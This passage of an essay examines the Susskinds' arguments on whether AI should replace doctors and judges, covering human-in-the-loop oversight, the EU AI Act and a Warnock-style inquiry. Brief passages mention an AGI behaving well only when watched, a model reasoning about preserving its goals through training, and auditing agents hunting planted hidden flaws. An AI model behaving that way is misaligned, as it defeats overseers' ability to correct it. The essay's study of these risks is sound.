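| 8 | 0 | Machine | Doctor | Doctor |

The middle two rows support Daniel's point. When the machine's errors fall from 15 to 5, the extra deaths from keeping doctors rise from 5 to 15, and the person with the mixed view no longer insists on keeping them.

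The bottom row is a problem for him. The machine makes no errors, but doctors make so few that replacing them would save only eight lives, and the person with the mixed view still wants a doctor. Since errors can't fall below zero, even perfect performance may not outweigh every other consideration. Daniel could reply that results include more than errors. A machine might also decide sooner, spare patients pain and free intensive-care beds for others, and those benefits have no obvious limit. That reply is fair, but then his conclusion depends on what else the machine can do and doesn't follow just from giving results some weight.

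The table also assumes that doctors work without the machine's help. With its advice, they might make 7 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 20, while the machine alone makes 5. Keeping doctors would then result in two extra deaths per 1,000 decisions, which the person with the mixed view would accept. Letting humans decide may therefore lead to few extra deaths if they know when to follow the machine's advice.

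The purely process-based view allows no exceptions, even when following it would lead to many avoidable deaths. If doctors made 20 fatal errors in every 1,000 decisions and the machine made none, people who hold this view would have to accept those 20 deaths. Daniel expects such cases to severely test their intuitions.

The purists' position is hard to defend in the case of life support, because the people who die are the ones the process is supposed to respect. A patient might also say in advance that she wants the machine to decide. If the hospital owes her a human decision, she can release it from that duty. A purist who would overrule her has to explain who else is owed a human decision.

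Such a table is much harder to draw up for life sentences. A patient either would have recovered or would not, but no later event reveals that a murderer's minimum term should have been 22 years instead of 25. Researchers can measure whether a court treats like cases alike, and a machine could well be more consistent. But they can't count wrong sentences as they might count wrong withdrawals of treatment, so there may never be the overwhelming case that Daniel has in mind, even if the machines improve.

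Paar (2026) goes further and argues that AI is structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making, so developers can't make it "good enough" by continuing to adjust it. On this view, a legal system could accommodate AI judges only by radically rethinking the judiciary's role in a democracy. That limit would pass Daniel's test because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs, though a society could still decide to rethink that role.

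Keeping human judges has drawbacks too. Tasioulas, drawing on Richard's book, cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. But life sentences make up a tiny part of any court's work, so a country could reserve them for human judges and still automate much of the courts' other work.

### The exceptions Richard allows

In 2018 Susskind listed three limitations of outcome-thinking. One is that a new way of working has to be sustainable, which may require keeping some of the existing staff and processes to feed the new system. For example, if hospitals stopped employing doctors, they might also stop producing the expert records the next program could learn from. Another is that clients may not know what they need. Both limitations still concern results, either in the long run or as a better-informed client would see them.

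His remaining exception is the only one that concerns process itself. He accepts that some working practices could be valuable for their own sake, but says "I struggle to find examples of this" and leaves it to traditionalists to make the case. Some lawyers would offer the courtroom as an example. Richard answers that "as a generality, I don't accept this", which leaves open that some courtrooms might qualify.

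By the following year, he seems to have considered criminal courts a possible exception. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Review of Online Courts and the Future of Justice (Susskind)*, he was more reticent about putting criminal cases online, partly because he wondered whether public hearings in a physical courtroom help to denounce the crime. Rose reports that in his new 2026 chapter he suggests criminal law might differ from other law, but only because human involvement "may be regarded as intrinsically important" (by society, Rose adds).

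Richard now has the kind of example he couldn't find in 2018. Daniel counts a limit as moral when people believe that a person ought to do the task, and many people probably believe this about sentencing. Their belief is more than a preference about the service they receive, since they would object to a machine sentencing a stranger. Richard may therefore have identified a moral limit in Daniel's sense.

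Susskind's remark, as Rose reports it, is about what people may believe, and he has not said that they are right. It would be true even if they were mistaken, but not if they changed their minds. It helps predict whether criminal judges will keep their jobs, but it gives a government no reason to keep them once the public no longer cares.

Denunciation might explain why a human being should pronounce even a sentence that the law has already fixed. A life sentence for murder expresses a community's condemnation as well as locking someone up, and perhaps a community can condemn only through one of its members. A machine could read out the same words without condemning anyone. This explanation would not apply to the life-support example, where nobody is condemning the patient.

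## Human oversight of AI, and who should set the limits

One way to respect a moral limit is to let the machine do most of the work but keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve the decision or be able to stop it. People may want a human there to catch the machine's errors, because they think a person ought to make certain decisions, or because they hope human input will keep the aims of AI systems in line with human values, which researchers call alignment. An arrangement that serves one purpose may not serve the others. For example, a technician who checks a diagnostic program for mistakes may never make a moral decision, and a conscientious judge may be bad at spotting a program's mistakes.

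### Catching errors

In the 2026 chapter that Rose quotes, Richard Susskind accepts that people are right to use today's generative AI with caution. But he expects it to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, and most systems to need no human supervision by then. He adds that a human in the loop will "more likely diminish than improve performance".

A calculation with invented figures shows how that could happen. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a machine's wrong answers but also overrules 5% of its right ones. If the machine gets 200 of every 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer fixes 100 of them and spoils 40 good answers, which cuts the total from 200 errors to 140. If a better machine gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 50, which raises the total from 10 to about 55. The reviewer adds more errors than they fix once the machine's error rate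 falls below about 9%.

Daniel Susskind thinks this has already happened in chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued that such a team was better than a human alone. Daniel now doubts that the human adds anything.

Experiments outside chess give Richard partial support. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

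In the randomised trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients described in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so there was no clear sign that the physicians improved on its answers.

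Physicians also miss errors that they are supposed to catch. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan advice from a chatbot on six cases. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who got sound advice, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

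The public may do even worse. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that did not use them. Richard expects AI to let people who are not lawyers handle their own legal affairs. This result suggests that an accurate system may not be enough for that, because it also has to prompt users for details they have failed to mention.

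These experiments used models that are now well out of date, and a current model would probably do better alone, which favours Richard's view. But researchers wrote most of the cases and had already decided which facts mattered. A model that does well on such cases could still fail in a hospital where the records are incomplete or the patients differ from those in its training data.

A much larger trial took place in real clinics, but it doesn't test Richard's forecast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, a program scored each scan for risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared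 with 73.8% without it, and didn't produce more false alarms.

The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it, even when fewer of them read each scan. But a radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial can't show whether removing the remaining radiologist would have led to more missed cancers or fewer.

Human supervisors may also get worse at the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Working without the AI, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. If the AI was the cause, Richard's forecast would be partly self-fulfilling,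 because people would become worse supervisors by relying on the systems they supervise.

Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, gave the usual case for human checks when he appeared alongside Daniel before the House of Lords Liaison Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). He called AI "really brittle" and warned against complacency, giving the example of a system in Durham that helped judge whether the police should keep people in custody overnight. People start to rely on the system because it seems to make the right decisions. He concluded that "we need that human in the loop", but the officer who checks the system can become complacent too.

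Daniel told the same committee that checking has become harder because today's systems are far more opaque than older ones, which followed rules that people had written. It was easy to see why an older system had recommended a diagnosis or a parole decision. The AI fallacy, as Susskind and Susskind call it, is relevant because a machine that reaches expert standard without copying an expert's reasoning also leaves the expert with less to check. She can compare its answer with her own, but if the machine is usually better, a disagreement more likely means she is wrong.

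Richard Susskind is probably right that once systems are much better than people, having people check every answer will make many of them worse. But someone still has to find out whether a program gets 10 or 200 cases in every 1,000 wrong, test it again when its patients or the law change, and withdraw it if it fails.

### Approving a machine's verdict

If a program recommends a minimum term for a murderer and a judge approves it, whether she has decided anything depends on what she did before signing. If she read the evidence, formed her own view and would have refused a term she thought unjust, the decision is hers even though she agreed with the program. If she signs forty recommendations in a morning and has never refused one, the program is in effect sentencing people. It would be hard to satisfy any of the grounds Daniel lists for a moral limit with a signature alone, because a signature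 doesn't show that anyone considered this defendant. A court could get better evidence that the judge formed her own view by making her record a provisional term before she sees the program's.

If programs become more accurate than professionals, as Susskind forecasts, the moral reason for keeping a human in the loop will conflict with the wish to avoid errors. A judge or doctor who really decides will sometimes depart from the program's recommendation, and most of those departures will be mistakes. One who always follows the program adds no mistakes but isn't really deciding. People who want a human to decide on life support will therefore have to defend this as a moral choice that makes decisions somewhat less accurate, not as a safety measure.

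The European Union's main rule on human oversight is Article 14 of its AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that help courts interpret facts and apply the law. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts.

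Article 14 mainly serves to catch errors. Its stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and for most systems it requires only that someone *can* intervene. It is stricter about face recognition and other remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but this is also a check on accuracy.

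The Act's preamble comes closer to the moral reason, stating that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and creates no duty of its own. The judge with forty recommendations might satisfy the letter of Article 14, provided she has the training and authority to refuse them.

### Keeping AI's aims in line with human values

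Daniel thinks that the moral task for people changes as AI becomes more general. With narrow systems, people want a human to make particular decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon or how to sentence a defendant. With AGI, the task is to give feedback to one system that works across all these fields, so that its actions fit human values. He observes that alignment researchers tacitly assume that people have a moral obligation to do this work themselves.

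The philosopher Ruth Chang connects the two tasks. Her 2024 essay *Human in the Loop!*, which Daniel quotes, describes the leading strategy for alignment as requiring human input "at critical junctures of machine processing". Daniel takes her to mean that keeping people in each morally important loop is a way of aligning AI as a whole. Chang is best known for her work on hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good either. A program that has to rank every pair of options will miss such cases, so it makes sense to design programs that recognise them and hand them to a person.

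Human review of critical steps could work well for a hospital program that refers a few difficult cases each week to a doctor. It is a less promising way to control an AGI, which might take millions of steps a day, because somebody would have to know in advance which steps were critical. An AGI with the wrong aims could also behave well whenever it expected a person to look.

Daniel's claim also needs to distinguish choosing the values an AI should follow from working out how to make it follow them. People have a strong moral claim to choose the values, since they will have to live with the result. Working out how to make an AI follow them is largely technical research, and it's not obvious why a person ought to do it if a machine could do it better. Many researchers hesitate to hand over this research because they fear that an AI with faulty aims might pass them on to its successors. This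 concern about outcomes is a reason for caution until someone can show that the AI is trustworthy, but it doesn't rest on a process-based moral theory.

Daniel notes one exception to the assumption that people should do the work. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI planned to train AI with human feedback, to train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally to train AI to do alignment research. OpenAI reasoned that evaluating such research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers would increasingly review the machines' work. The plan therefore keeps humans involved as reviewers, but puts them in the position of Qazi's physicians, who had to notice when a fluent and usually reliable system was wrong.

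AI now does much of the work in such research. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. People still direct much of the work, at least at Google DeepMind. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of that company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

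AI has also taken on parts of alignment research. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic tested an AI agent on a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw in its aims. A single agent identified the flaw in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents did so in 42%. The researchers could score those attempts because they had planted the flaw, but nobody has a list of a new model's flaws to check an agent's findings against.

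*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), by the safety laboratory Apollo Research, gives a reason not to leave the job to AI alone. It reports that a model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training would affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. An AI that helped to align its successors would have far more opportunity to preserve them.

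### Public debate and the Warnock model

The Susskinds want the public to help set the limits. When Richard gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2017, he mentioned the subject only briefly. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records him saying, in an answer about jobs, that people might decide to limit what machines "ought to be able to do". When a member later asked what people needed to know to make informed choices about their careers, Richard called for a public debate led by government. He repeated the comparison with Mary Warnock's inquiry into human fertilisation that he had made to Abrams two years earlier.

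Yet when the peers asked each witness for a single recommendation, Richard Susskind proposed a Minister for AI, who would encourage departments and industry to use AI and also consider its legal implications. Those duties could conflict, because a minister whose success depends on how widely courts adopt AI may not be the right person to decide what courts should never use it for.

The committee's main recommendation, in its April 2018 report, was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018). Pope Leo XIV took a related position in October 2026, when he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.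 Neither "autonomous" nor "oversight" makes clear whether a person must make the decision or may simply approve it.

In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding described the Warnock inquiry as a British model for dealing with a global technology that, like AI, had created great opportunity and great fear. In her speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she said that Warnock's team had settled "not what could be, but what ought to be". She contrasted this with the work of the government's AI Security Institute, which studies what models do rather than what they should do, and asked ministers to consider something like the Warnock inquiry for AI.

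Her example was the rule that researchers may not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time, she said, they could manage only a couple of days, so the limit stopped almost nothing when Warnock proposed it. It lasted for forty years, and people are debating it again now that scientists have come much closer to it. A ban on machines passing life sentences would have the same advantage today, since no court would have to give up a system it relies on. The ban would be harder to introduce once a government had saved money with such a system, or once defendants had begun to prefer being sentenced by one.

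However, Harding was speaking about AGI, which the Warnock model suits less well than it suits the Susskinds' two examples. Embryo research takes place in laboratories that an authority can license and inspect. Courts and hospitals are similar, so a national rule could require humans to make the decisions about life sentences and the withdrawal of life support. But a company can develop an AGI in one country and people can use it in another, so Britain could decide what such a system ought to do and still have little influence over it.

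An inquiry also can't prove that a limit is morally right, but it can produce a rule that people who disagree are willing to accept, and it can make them give their reasons in public. An inquiry into life sentences, for instance, could ask whether people object to machine judges because they expect mistakes or because they think the defendant is owed a decision by a person. Better machines would address only the first objection.

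Two other academics who gave evidence to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence raised issues that an inquiry could miss. The anthropologist Henrietta Moore complained of a "democratic deficit", because nobody had asked the workers AI would affect to help shape it. An inquiry on the Susskinds' examples would need to hear from prisoners, patients and bereaved families as well as from judges and doctors. The historian David Edgerton warned that talking about technology ethically can be a way of not talking about it "economically and politically". For example, a committee might agree on who should turn off life support without asking who owns the program that advises the doctor.

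Daniel has given a practical reason not to leave such questions to the people who build the systems. He told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the finest computer scientists "are not necessarily hired for the sensitivity of their moral reasoning". He wanted academics to turn their work on ethics into practical guidance, and companies to make their systems transparent enough for users to scrutinise. These measures would help an engineer who wants to do the right thing, but they would not decide what a company may do when the public objects.

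Richard Susskind argues more urgently for control in *How to Think About AI* (2025). He believes the genie is only half out of the bottle, and The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025) reports that he gives people about another decade before that changes. Gibb (2025), in *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age*, reports that he thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely, calls those who dismiss the risk "either disingenuous or plain daft", and wants action within the decade through national and international law. She also notes that he gives few concrete answers, for example on where to draw the line in the copyright dispute.

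Michael Cross, who reviewed the book for the Law Gazette, says it implies that people who concentrate on how AI works now risk regulating today's technology instead of what is coming, and that technologists will answer the difficult questions if everyone else avoids them. Outcome-thinking is useful here because a law about chatbots that predict the next word may soon be obsolete, while a law that reserves life sentences for human judges would apply to any machine, however it worked.

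Richard wants urgent action to control AI, but he also expects most systems to need no supervision by the early 2030s. These views are compatible if he means that people should stop checking individual answers but keep control over which systems exist and what they may do. In that case, the laws he wants would have to replace much of the supervision that people do now. Those laws could take a long time to pass. The Warnock committee began work in 1982 and reported in 1984, but Parliament did not pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act until 1990. At that pace, an inquiry that began in 2027 would lead to a law in 2035, at the end of Richard's decade.
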